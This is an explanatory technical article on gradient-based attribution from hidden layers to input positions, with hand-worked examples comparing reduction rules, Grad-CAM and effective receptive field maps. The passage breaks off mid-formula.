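# Gradient Attribution from Intermediate Layers to Input Positions, Compared with Grad-CAM and the Effective Receptive Field

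## What a gradient from a hidden layer measures

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a series of simple calculations. Gradient attribution from an intermediate layer estimates, for each pixel, word or slice of sound in the input, how much the results in the middle of that series would change if that piece changed very slightly. Two better-known techniques, Grad-CAM and effective receptive field analysis, also use gradients but start the calculation elsewhere in the network, so their heatmaps mean different things even when they look alike.

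### Layers, positions and features

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, each number runs from 0 to 255 (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). Each pixel is an input position. The network processes the grid in layers. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a simple rule to each sum. One very common rule, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, and attribution methods are applied afterwards, with the weights fixed.

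In an image network, a layer usually outputs another grid. Scardapane (2024), in *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*, describes each pixel as having a set of features that the layers update in parallel, with three features at the input and often several hundred in later layers. Each number at a position is one feature dimension, called a channel in image networks. An intermediate layer (or hidden layer) is any layer between the input and the final output, and its values are called features or activations. The grid often shrinks from earlier to later layers, so a single position in a late layer corresponds to a patch of pixels.

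For text, the network first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One token cannot change slightly into another, so the network replaces each with a list of numbers, called its embedding, which can change by any amount. "The cat sat" then has three positions, with perhaps several hundred numbers at each. A recording becomes a row of audio frames, each covering a small fraction of a second. From here on, the mathematics is the same for all three kinds of input.

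### The Jacobian of a layer

A derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes as another does. It is the slope at one point, so estimates based on it are reliable only near that point. Scardapane's example is the function $f(x) = x^2 - 1.5x$ at $x = 0.5$, where the value and the derivative are both −0.5. If $x$ moves to 0.51, the estimate from the derivative is −0.5050, and the true value is −0.5049. If $x$ moves to 2, the estimate is −1.25, and the true value is 1.

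Now let the changing quantity be one feature of a hidden layer. Write $h_k$ for feature number $k$, counting through all the positions and feature dimensions of the layer, and $x_i$ for input value number $i$. The derivative of $h_k$ with respect to $x_i$ is the rate at which that feature changes when that input value changes and every other input value stays put. A table of all these derivatives, with a row for each feature and a column for each input value, is the layer's Jacobian:

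$$J_{ki} = \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Row $k$ of the Jacobian gives the sensitivity of feature $k$ to each input value, and column $i$ gives the effect of a small change in input value $i$ on every feature in the layer.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. A layer of ordinary size, with a 14 by 14 grid of positions and 512 features at each, has 100,352 features, so its Jacobian has about 15 billion entries. The Jacobian also changes from image to image, because different images switch different ReLUs on and off.

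### Why one backward pass gives one weighted sum

Nobody has to write the table out in order to use it. Because the network is a chain, the chain rule of calculus makes the Jacobian a product of smaller ones, one for each layer on the way:

$$J = J_L \cdots J_2 J_1$$

Backpropagation works through this product from the left, from the chosen layer back to the input. The user supplies a starting list of weights $v$, one for each feature in the chosen layer. The program multiplies this list into $J_L$, which gives a new list with one number for each value that entered that layer. It then multiplies the new list into the next Jacobian, and so on back to the input, so it only has to carry a list from one step to the next. It doesn't need to write out the individual Jacobians either. At a weighted sum, the backward step reuses the layer's own weights. At a ReLU, it passes a number back unchanged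 if the ReLU's input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise, so the program must first run the network forwards and store the values along the way.

What arrives at input value $i$ is

$$(v^\top J)_i = \sum_k v_k \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\Big(\sum_k v_k h_k\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a single number, the weighted sum of the features. That is, it lists the derivatives of that sum with respect to every input value. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) sets the computation up this way, by turning a function with many outputs into one with a single output and differentiating that. So a backward pass adds the rows of the Jacobian, each multiplied by its weight, and the individual rows cannot be recovered from the sum. Suppose brightening a pixel slightly raises one feature at a rate of 3 and lowers another at a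 rate of 3. With a starting signal of all ones, the pass returns zero for this pixel, as it would for a pixel that affects neither feature.

A starting signal with a 1 for one feature and 0 for all the rest isolates a single row, so getting every row takes one backward sweep per feature. *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018) counts $m$ backward sweeps for a function with $m$ outputs, and states that running the function and one sweep together takes at most four times as much computation as running the function alone. A single sweep is therefore manageable, but the layer has 100,352 rows, and repeating the sweep for each one takes a great deal of computation. The forward version of the calculation does not help. *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as extracting one column at a time, and the example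 image gives the matrix even more columns than the layer gives it rows.

### The method in four steps

The basic recipe is short.

1. Choose an intermediate layer.
2. Choose a starting signal, which gives every feature in that layer a weight. The weight may be zero.
3. Backpropagate to the input. This yields one derivative for every input value.
4. Reduce the derivatives to one number per input position. A pixel has three of them and a token may have hundreds, so some rule has to combine them, for example a mean of absolute values, and the choice of rule changes the map.

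The result is a layer influence map. In practice, the second step is often a single argument in a line of code. In PyTorch, a widely used software library, this argument is `grad_outputs`, which the documentation describes as the "vector" in the vector-Jacobian product. The signal can also be implicit. In the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret runs images through only the convolutional part of a network, picks the largest output feature value, and backpropagates from it. This is equivalent to giving the strongest feature a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0.

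In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe to language models that predict the next token. They use the last hidden layer at the last position. Computing the whole Jacobian for that position would take one backward pass per feature dimension, but they found that a single pass with a well-chosen $v$ was enough. They then reduce the derivatives at each token to their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. If $v$ has length one, this norm is the most that the hidden features can move in the direction $v$, per unit of distance, when that token's embedding moves a tiny distance in any direction. For one of their examples, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card, less than the 0.069 seconds of the forward pass.

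They tried several starting signals on the same hidden layer, and the resulting maps mean largely different things. One signal follows the score of a particular next word. In the small model LLaMA-3.2 1B, the prediction that a person was "liberal" traced back mainly to the token "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". Another signal follows the direction in which a small change would most alter the whole set of predicted probabilities, regardless of which word is most likely.

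### Three things to start from

The starting signal therefore matters more than any other choice in the method. If the backward pass starts with weights on all the features of a layer, the map shows which input positions the layer depends on. If it starts at a class score (the network's output for one class before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities), the map shows which positions that score depends on. *Grad-CAM* (2016) also starts at the class score but takes its gradients at a hidden layer instead of at the pixels. If all the weight is on the central position of a layer, the map shows which positions the central unit depends on, and this is the usual way to measure the effective receptive field.

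In a photograph of a lawn with a dog in the far left corner, a layer of texture features may be sensitive to almost every pixel of grass, while the score for "dog" may depend mostly on the dog's head. The central unit depends only on pixels within its receptive field, so if the dog lies outside that field, it will not appear in the unit's map. A researcher who mistook this map for the map of the "dog" score would conclude that the network ignores the dog.

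The earliest maps of this sort for image networks started from the class score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of one class. It uses the best linear approximation of the network near that image, $S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b$, where $w$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. The class saliency map takes the absolute values of $w$ and keeps the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, which requires one backward pass. The paper also notes that gradients can visualise activity in any layer. It shows that the method of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which projects hidden features back to the image, differs from the gradient calculation only in how it treats ReLUs.

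### A very small change at one input

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change at one particular input. A bright spot on such a map therefore doesn't show by itself that the network uses that part of the input, or that the layer encodes information about it.

Inputs can rank differently by the effect of a small change than by the effect of removal, even in a simple linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra unit of money adds far more to the predicted capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the person has put 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, removing the first lowers the predicted capital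 by 1,050, while removing the second lowers it by only 500. Both rankings are correct, and Ancona and colleagues call the derivative a local attribution and the effect of removal a global one.

With a non-linear function, the gradient can miss the effect of deletion entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, yet setting $x$ to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. The outputs of real networks can flatten in the same way. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) recorded the output of Inception, an image classifier, while brightening images in steps from black. For most images, the output had levelled off by the time the pixels reached a fifth of their true brightness. The gradient at full brightness can therefore be tiny even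 though the output depends on the image.

The gradient also describes the network's behavior only at one particular input. Fleuret's slides reproduce a result of Smilkov and colleagues, who moved from one image to another so similar that a person could not tell them apart. The derivatives at a single pixel fluctuated strongly along the path, although the classifier got every image on it right.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* measured the effect of deletion directly by covering parts of an image and observing the classifier's output. This takes a separate forward pass for each position of the cover, and Ancona and colleagues found that the size of the grey patch strongly affected which parts of the image seemed to matter. In some settings the gradient, which takes less computation, is a decent guide to the effect of deletion. Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with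 the highest influence scores with zeros and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, on a test of long-range reading, the drop averaged 1.32 for their best maps and 0.26 for tokens chosen at random. This is good evidence for those models and tasks, but it doesn't necessarily apply to a hidden layer in the middle of an image network, where there may be no correct answer whose probability could fall.

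Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this causal. Liu and colleagues do, but they mean causality in a linear approximation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count all gradient-based methods as associational unless one adds assumptions about how the data arise. This seems too strict for a plain gradient, because changing one input number inside a fixed network is an intervention, and the derivative is its exact first-order effect. Sarpong and Commey's warning does apply to conclusions about the world outside the network. For example, a doctor cannot learn from the derivative at a pixel what would happen if the patient's lung were different.

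The gradient also does not measure how much information a feature carries about the input. A feature that equals 1 when a pixel is brighter than some threshold and 0 when it is darker gives definite information about the pixel, yet its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. Multiplying every feature in a layer by ten makes every derivative ten times larger without changing the information in the layer. Larger raw gradients at one layer than at another therefore do not show that the first layer retains more of the input.

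## A three-input network worked by hand

A network with three inputs and six features is small enough to differentiate on paper. Let the inputs be the loudness of three successive audio frames, $x = (1, 2, 4)$, with silence before the first, so $x_0 = 0$. The hidden layer has three positions, and each position $p$ holds two features:

$$a_p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_{p-1} + x_p), \qquad b_p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_p - x_{p-1})$$

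The first feature adds each frame to the one before it, and the second measures the rise from one frame to the next. For this input, $a = (1, 3, 6)$ and $b = (1, 1, 2)$. The class score is the sum of the second feature, $S = b_1 + b_2 + b_3 = 4$, so the class might be "getting louder".

Every ReLU in the layer receives a positive number, so every one passes its derivative on unchanged. The Jacobian has six rows and three columns:

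| Feature | Value | Derivative for $x_1$ | Derivative for $x_2$ | Derivative for $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $b_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $b_2$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b_3$ | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Six different maps follow from these few numbers.

| Map | What the backward pass starts from | Reduction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
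| Whole layer, absolute | Each of the six features in turn | Sum of absolute values | (4, 4, 2) |
| Whole layer, plain sum | All six features together | None | (2, 2, 2) |
| Central position, absolute | $a_2$ and $b_2$ in turn | Mean of absolute values | (1, 1, 0) |
| Central position, plain sum | $a_2$ and $b_2$ together | None | (0, 2, 0) |
| Class-score gradient | $S$ | None | (0, 0, 1) |
| Grad-CAM | $S$, stopping at the hidden layer | Positive part of a weighted sum of features | (1, 1, 2) |

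### Why the six maps differ

In the first map, $x_3$ gets half as much attribution as the other inputs because the recording ends there. Frames 1 and 2 each feed two positions of the layer, while frame 3 feeds only one. Convolutional image networks have the same edge effect because fewer placements of a filter cover a pixel at the border. A dim border on a whole-layer map may therefore be due only to this effect.

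The plain sum makes all three frames look equal. At position 2 the two features add up to $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_2 - x_1) = 2x_2$, so $x_1$ cancels. In the same way, $x_2$ cancels at position 3, and the sum over the whole layer is $2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, with gradient (2, 2, 2). A researcher who saw only this gradient could reasonably conclude that each position depends only on its own frame, although four of the six features combine two frames.

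The error is easier to see at the central position, where the plain sum gives frame 1 a value of zero. If $x_1$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the two features there change from (3, 1) to (3.1, 0.9), while their total stays at 4. These changes don't cancel in the mean absolute derivative, which gives (1, 1, 0). Both central maps correctly give zero for $x_3$, because neither feature at position 2 depends on the third frame.

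The class-score gradient also involves cancellation, but here the network does the cancelling. The rises add up to $x_1 + (x_2 - x_1) + (x_3 - x_2) = x_3$, so while loudness keeps rising, the score equals the loudness of the last frame. A slightly louder first frame makes the first rise larger and the second one smaller by the same amount. The zeros in (0, 0, 1) therefore mean that small changes to the first two frames leave the score unchanged, whereas the zero in (0, 2, 0) describes the sum of $a_2$ and $b_2$, which the network never computes.

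Even a correct zero gradient holds only for small changes in the input. If $x_2$ falls from 2 to 0, $b_2$ switches off, $b_3$ grows to 4, and the score rises from 4 to 5.

Grad-CAM differentiates the same score, but only back to the hidden layer. The derivative of $S$ is 0 with respect to every $a_p$ and 1 with respect to every $b_p$, so the average gradients, which serve as weights, are 0 and 1. The weighted sum of the features is $b$, and its positive part is (1, 1, 2). Positions 1 and 2 have positive values because $b$, which contributes to the score, is active there, regardless of how a small change in the corresponding frames would affect the score. The three values belong to positions in the hidden layer, and position 3 is computed from frames 2 and 3. Stretching a Grad-CAM map over the input, as people usually do with images, hides this.

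### An absolute value cannot undo a sum

Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, averaging the features before the backward pass gives exactly the same result as computing every feature's gradient and averaging afterwards, provided that nothing happens in between. What changes the map is an absolute value, a square or a positive part applied to the separate derivatives before they are added. For input value $i$,

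$$\Big|\sum_k J_{ki}\Big| \le \sum_k |J_{ki}|$$

and the two sides are equal only if no two derivatives have opposite signs.

Taking the absolute value at the end does not distinguish $x_1$ from $x_3$. At the central position, $x_1$ has the derivatives 1 and −1, while $x_3$ has 0 and 0. Backpropagation sums each pair to zero at the input, so any rule applied to that sum gives the same result for both frames.

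Because of how PyTorch works, it is easy to make this mistake without noticing. When the quantity to differentiate has more than one value, *torch.autograd.backward* requires a starting vector and computes that vector's product with the Jacobian. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017) shows that adding the values first, with `Q.sum().backward()`, is equivalent to passing a vector of ones. This is harmless in the tutorial's example because each output depends on its own pair of inputs. In a hidden layer, where hundreds of features depend on the same pixel, adding `.sum()` to meet the requirement means choosing the starting vector most exposed to cancellation between features of opposite sign.

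There is an exact expression for what the sum loses. Write $\bar J_i$ for the mean of the $n$ derivatives in column $i$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k J_{ki}^2 = \bar J_i^{\,2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \big(J_{ki} - \bar J_i\big)^2$$

The mean square equals the squared mean plus the spread, and a backward pass from the plain sum recovers only the squared mean. At the central position the three terms are 1 = 0 + 1 for $x_1$ and 1 = 1 + 0 for $x_2$. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) prove the same identity for whole gradients. They train an image generator against a critic, a second network that gives many scores to each image, and keep training stable by penalising steep gradients in the critic. The usual penalty uses the gradient of the average score. They show that this constrains only one direction in the space of scores, so a critic whose separate gradients are large but cancel is not penalised.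 When they penalised every score's gradient instead, the FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, improved from 12.08 to 11.03. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the averaged gradient was missing sensitivities large enough to affect training. This result does not show how much cancels in the hidden layers of a classifier or a language model, but that can be measured for a given layer by computing both sides of the identity.

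### Five reductions compared

Every derivative in the small network is 1, −1 or 0, so absolute values and squares agree there. They come apart when the derivatives differ in size. Suppose a layer has four features, and consider four input values, each with its own list of derivatives:

| Reduction | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
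| L2 norm | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean positive part | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Signed mean | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The mean absolute value does not distinguish one strong effect from several weak ones, while the L2 norm and the sum of squares both give more weight to the strong one. The sum of squares is the square of the L2 norm, so the two always rank inputs in the same order. However, a pixel with twice the norm has four times the sum of squares, so a plot of the squares looks more concentrated than a plot of the norm for the same derivatives.

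*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) uses the fact that adding small random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every input value moves the outputs by an average squared distance of about $\sigma^2$ times the sum of all squared derivatives. If the noise is added to only one input value, the sum covers only that input's column of derivatives. In the small network, moving $x_1$ up or down by 0.1 shifts $a_2$ and $b_2$ by 0.1 each, so the squared distance is 0.02, which is 0.01 times the column's sum of squares, 2.

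Squared L2 norms can also be summed across tokens to give the contribution of a whole word. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that both the squared L2 norm and the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) are additive in this way. The plain L2 norm is not. If a word consists of two tokens with gradient norms 3 and 4, the norm for the whole word is 5, because 9 + 16 = 25, whereas adding the two norms gives 7. The difference matters when comparing long words with short ones, or one sentence with another, but not when colouring in single tokens.

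For the central position, the L2 norm gives (1.41, 1.41, 0). *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses an L2 norm for the language model BERT and divides each token's norm by the total over all tokens, which here would give (0.5, 0.5, 0). The division keeps the ranking but discards the overall size.

The positive part and the signed mean depend on the sign of each feature, which is often arbitrary outside a ReLU layer. Reversing the sign of a hidden feature and of the weights that later layers apply to it would leave the network's outputs unchanged. It would change the layer's positive-part and signed-mean maps, but not the absolute and squared ones. After a ReLU, the sign has more meaning, because zero means "off" and a positive derivative means that the feature becomes more active. But an input that suppresses a feature influences the layer as much as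 one that excites it to the same degree, and a positive-part map omits the suppressing input.

A similar argument favors squares over absolute values in layers where the individual features have no special status. The two central features can be replaced with $(a_2 + b_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a_2 - b_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which equal $\sqrt{2}\,x_2$ and $\sqrt{2}\,x_1$. This rotates the axes and loses no information, since the old features can be computed from the new ones. The sums of squared derivatives are still (2, 2, 0), but the sums of absolute values drop from (2, 2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41, 0). Both maps still treat the two frames alike here, but in general a rotation can change the ranking of inputs by absolute value but not by squares.

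### Averaging over the layer and averaging over the input

The small network has one number per input position. With pixels or tokens, a map involves two separate reductions, one over the hidden layer's features and one over the input's features, and derivatives can cancel in either.

Let the three positions be pixels instead of frames, and let each $x_p$ be the pixel's red value minus its green value. The derivative with respect to red then equals the derivative with respect to $x_p$, and the derivative with respect to green is its negative. For the single feature $a_2$, the red derivatives are (1, 1, 0) and the green ones are (−1, −1, 0). Averaging the two colours gives (0, 0, 0), while averaging their absolute values gives (1, 1, 0). The signed map is zero everywhere even though there was only one feature and so no summing over the layer.

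The signed average over colours measures the effect of brightening a pixel by raising all its colours equally. The blank map correctly shows that this has no effect, since the network responds only to the difference between red and green. The corresponding change to a word embedding would add the same amount to each of several hundred numbers, which is seldom of interest, so a norm is safer for text. The norms that Liu and colleagues take over each token's embedding prevent cancellation on the input side. The starting vector still merges the layer's features into one weighted sum, as they intend.

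A third average, over many images, often follows. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) average the features at the centre of a layer before the backward pass and average the three colour derivatives after it. They then keep only the positive part for each image before averaging over images, because a pixel's negative gradient in one image would otherwise cancel its positive gradient in another. This prevents cancellation between images, but derivatives of opposite sign can already have cancelled in the two earlier averages.

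The small network shows how the recipe can distort a map. For $x = (1, 2, 4)$ it gives (0, 1, 0) at the central position. For a second input, $x = (2, 1, 4)$, the second frame is quieter than the first, so $b_2$ switches off, only $a_2$ contributes, and the recipe gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). The average over the two inputs is (0.25, 0.75, 0). Taking absolute values feature by feature instead gives (1, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), which average to (0.75, 0.75, 0). Averaging in the second input makes frame 1 visible again, but at a third of the strength of frame 2, although the central features are equally sensitive to both frames for each input. A map averaged over thousands of images can be smooth and still contain this kind of bias.

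### The layer-normalisation trap

In some networks the plain sum is guaranteed to fail. Many transformers, the type of network behind current language models, apply layer normalisation to the features at each position. If $z_1, \dots, z_d$ are the features at one position, $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma^2$ their variance, the normalised features are

$$h_k = \gamma_k\, n_k + \beta_k, \qquad n_k = \frac{z_k - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

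where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) calls the learned numbers $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ the gain and the bias.

Suppose first that all the gains are equal. The numbers $z_k - \mu$ add up to zero for every input, so the sum of the $h_k$ is constant. Its gradient is therefore zero, and a backward pass from it returns a blank map for every image or sentence.

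Subtracting the mean is enough to produce the effect in the small network. The central features are (3, 1) and their mean is 2, so the centred features are (1, −1), or $(x_1, -x_1)$ in terms of the inputs. The mean absolute derivative is (1, 0, 0), but the plain sum gives (0, 0, 0) even though the position now depends only on $x_1$. The zeros for $x_2$ are correct, because $x_2$ raised both features equally and the subtraction removed it. The example leaves out the division by the spread because any two unequal numbers, once centred and divided by their spread, become 1 and −1, so every derivative would be zero.

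Trained gains are not all equal, and this arguably makes matters worse. Because the $n_k$ add up to zero, subtracting the average gain $\bar\gamma$ from every gain changes nothing:

$$\sum_k \gamma_k n_k = \sum_k (\gamma_k - \bar\gamma)\, n_k$$

The map is no longer blank, but it weights each feature by how far its gain differs from the average, and nobody chose that weighting. A researcher who sees a blank map at least knows that something is wrong. Rounding can hide even a blank map, because a computer may return values around a ten-millionth instead of exact zeros, and plotting software that stretches every map to the full range of colours will show those values as a visible pattern.

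Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the features and does not subtract the mean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among them. RMSNorm does not force the features to sum to zero, but *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that the hidden vectors in these models are orthogonal to the vector of ones anyway, so the features at a position sum to roughly zero. The gradient of the sum can still be nonzero, but it is a poor summary of the layer because it measures change along a direction in which the hidden vectors have almost no component.

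RMSNorm also causes a problem for another starting signal used by Liu and colleagues, the gradient of the length of the final normalised vector. This length controls how sharply peaked the predicted probabilities are. RMSNorm fixes the length of the feature vector before applying the gains, so with equal gains the gradient would be practically zero. In a LLaMA model, the resulting map therefore exists almost entirely because the gains are uneven. The map evidently still carries information, because in tests that removed tokens, this signal and the one for the whole distribution of predictions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Unlike an arbitrary sum, the length of this vector affects the prediction, and the uneven gains are part of how the model sets it.

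### The cost of the exact map

To take absolute values before adding, the program must compute each row of the Jacobian separately, which takes one backward pass per row. The small network needs six passes, or two for the central position alone. At ten milliseconds a pass, the layer with 100,352 features in the earlier example would take about 17 minutes per image, and a single position in that layer, with 512 features, would take about five seconds.

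The documentation of JAX, another differentiation library, shows how to send many starting signals back at once. On its small example, 128 signals took 70.5 milliseconds one after another and 3.46 milliseconds as a batch. Batching keeps the hardware busier but does not reduce the amount of arithmetic. Memory limits how many signals fit in a batch, since backpropagation already needs more memory as the network gets deeper.

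Signed sums avoid this extra computation, which helps explain their popularity. *JaRS* (2026), a method for finding memorised regions in images made by diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise), is designed to take advantage of this. It adds up the derivatives along each row of the Jacobian instead of each column. Because the sum is signed, it needs only one product with the Jacobian per channel, whereas a sum of absolute values cannot be computed this way. The method approximates each product with two forward passes and no backward pass.

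### Random signs

For squares, a cheap estimate exists. Give every feature a weight of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, make one backward pass, and square what arrives at each input value. Since $v_k^2 = 1$,

$$\Big(\sum_k v_k J_{ki}\Big)^2 = \sum_k J_{ki}^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} v_k v_l\, J_{ki} J_{li}$$

Each product $v_k v_l$ is as likely to be +1 as −1, so the second term averages to zero over many tosses. The mean squared gradient therefore equals the sum of the squared derivatives, including derivatives that would cancel in a plain sum.

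The central position has only two features, so all four possible signals fit in a table:

| Signs for $a_2$ and $b_2$ | Gradient | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| +1, −1 | (2, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| −1, +1 | (−2, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| −1, −1 | (0, −2, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Mean | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |

The Jacobian's rows for the two features are (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and their squares add up to (2, 2, 0), as expected. The first signal in the table is the plain sum, so the misleading map from earlier is one of four equally likely draws. The gradients must be squared before they are averaged, because the unsquared gradients average to zero at every position.

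In pseudocode, the exact map and the estimate look like this:

```
h = hidden_layer(x)                  # forward pass; h has n features

# exact sum of absolute derivatives: n backward passes
total = zeros shaped like x
for k = 1 to n:
    v = zeros shaped like h;  v[k] = 1
    g = backward(h, v)               # row k of the Jacobian
    total = total + abs(g)

# estimated sum of squared derivatives: P backward passes
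total = zeros shaped like x
repeat P times:
    v = random signs (+1 or -1) shaped like h
    g = backward(h, v)
    total = total + g * g
total = total / P

# either way: add up total over the features of each input position
```

For a single position of the layer, $v$ is zero at all other positions. By default, PyTorch frees the stored forward pass after one backward call, and it adds each new gradient to those from earlier calls. If the programmer forgets to clear the old values, the second pass, at the central position, returns (0, 2, 0), the sum of both rows, instead of (−1, 1, 0). The absolute values then total (1, 3, 0) instead of (2, 2, 0), because the rows partly cancel, which the code was written to prevent.

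A single random signal can be enough for training but useless for a map of the inputs. Li and colleagues use one signal per image, and *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) found that, for a small network trained on handwritten digits, using one random vector instead of the exact calculation made a negligible difference to accuracy and to the size of the Jacobian. Both methods need only the total over all input values. At the central position, that total is 4 for all four signals, so a single pass gives it exactly. However, the map from the same pass assigns the whole total to either $x_1$ or $x_2$ and nothing to the other.

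The variance formula that Li and colleagues prove also covers a single column of the Jacobian. It implies that with $P$ signals the standard error at each input value is at most $\sqrt{2/P}$ times the true value. With 200 signals, the error is at most 10 per cent of the true value however many features the layer has, so the layer with 100,352 features needs 200 passes instead of 100,352. For one position with 512 features the saving is small, and the exact calculation is probably better. Random signs are also slightly more accurate than random numbers from a normal distribution, whose squares vary and add noise.

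The estimate works at any layer. *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) defines it for the output of a particular layer of a language model, using random vectors of length one. With these vectors, the squared gradient must be multiplied by the number of features to recover the full sum of squares.

Random signs cannot be used to compute the mean absolute derivative. Averaging the absolute values of the random gradients gives 1 for $x_1$ at the central position, but the absolute derivatives there add up to 2. When a layer has many features and none of them dominates, this average is about 0.8 times the L2 norm of the column. Getting the absolute values therefore requires computing each row separately or estimating the sum from a sample of rows.

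## The effective receptive field: gradients from the central position

The size and arrangement of the layers in a convolutional network determine which pixels can affect a unit, but not how much each pixel matters. Effective receptive field analysis measures this with a gradient. Luo, Li and colleagues introduced the method in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which they first presented at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2016.

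### Two receptive fields

Each unit in a convolutional layer computes a weighted sum over a small window of the layer below. The weights form a $k \times k$ grid called the kernel, which the layer applies at every position. The theoretical receptive field of a unit contains all the input positions that could affect it, given the architecture alone. If the kernel moves one position at a time, each layer adds $k-1$ pixels to the field's width, so 20 layers of 3×3 kernels give 41 pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula for a network without branches,

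$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{n} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions by which the kernel of layer $i$ moves each time. A layer with a stride of 2 doubles what every later layer adds. For the image classifier ResNet-50 they calculate a width of 483 pixels, and for the deeper ResNet-152 a width of 1,507. Such networks usually receive images 224 pixels wide, so for a unit near the middle of the last layer the theoretical field rules out nothing.

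The effective receptive field (ERF) contains only the pixels that have a non-negligible measured effect on the unit. However, Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use the same term for the theoretical receptive field. They report a field of 400 pixels for part of a network that estimates human poses, which they calculate from kernel sizes and strides without using gradients.

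### A gradient of 1 at the centre

To measure the ERF, Luo and colleagues run an input through the network and set the output gradient to 1 at the centre of the output plane and 0 elsewhere. They then backpropagate to the input, which gives the derivative of the central unit with respect to each pixel. The calculation needs no class label or loss function. Since the derivative usually depends on the input, they average the maps over many inputs and, for untrained networks, over many random draws of the weights.

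Their analysis assumes one feature per position. They state that similar results follow easily for several channels, but one of the paper's NIPS 2016 reviewers did not find this obvious. In practice, whoever makes the map must decide how to combine the central features. Averaging them before the backward pass, as Kim and colleagues do, allows the cancellation seen in the three-input network. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) avoids this by summing the absolute derivatives of all 3,072 central features with respect to all three colours, then averaging over test images.

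### Why the map is bell-shaped

Take a one-dimensional image and a network with kernels of size 2, all weights equal to 1, and no ReLUs. The last unit adds two neighbouring values from the layer below, so the backward pass copies the starting 1 to both of them. Each copy then goes to two positions in the next layer down, and copies that land on the same position add up:

| Layers passed | Gradient |
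|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 3, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 |

These are the rows of Pascal's triangle. After $n$ layers, position $t$ holds the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{t}$, which counts the paths from that pixel to the unit. Pixels in the middle have many paths, while a pixel at the edge has only one.

Multiplying polynomials extends the calculation to larger kernels. Write a kernel of size $k$ as $1 + z + \dots + z^{k-1}$, with the power of $z$ marking the position. Each step back through a layer multiplies the gradient by this polynomial, so after $n$ layers the gradient at position $t$ is the coefficient of $z^t$ in

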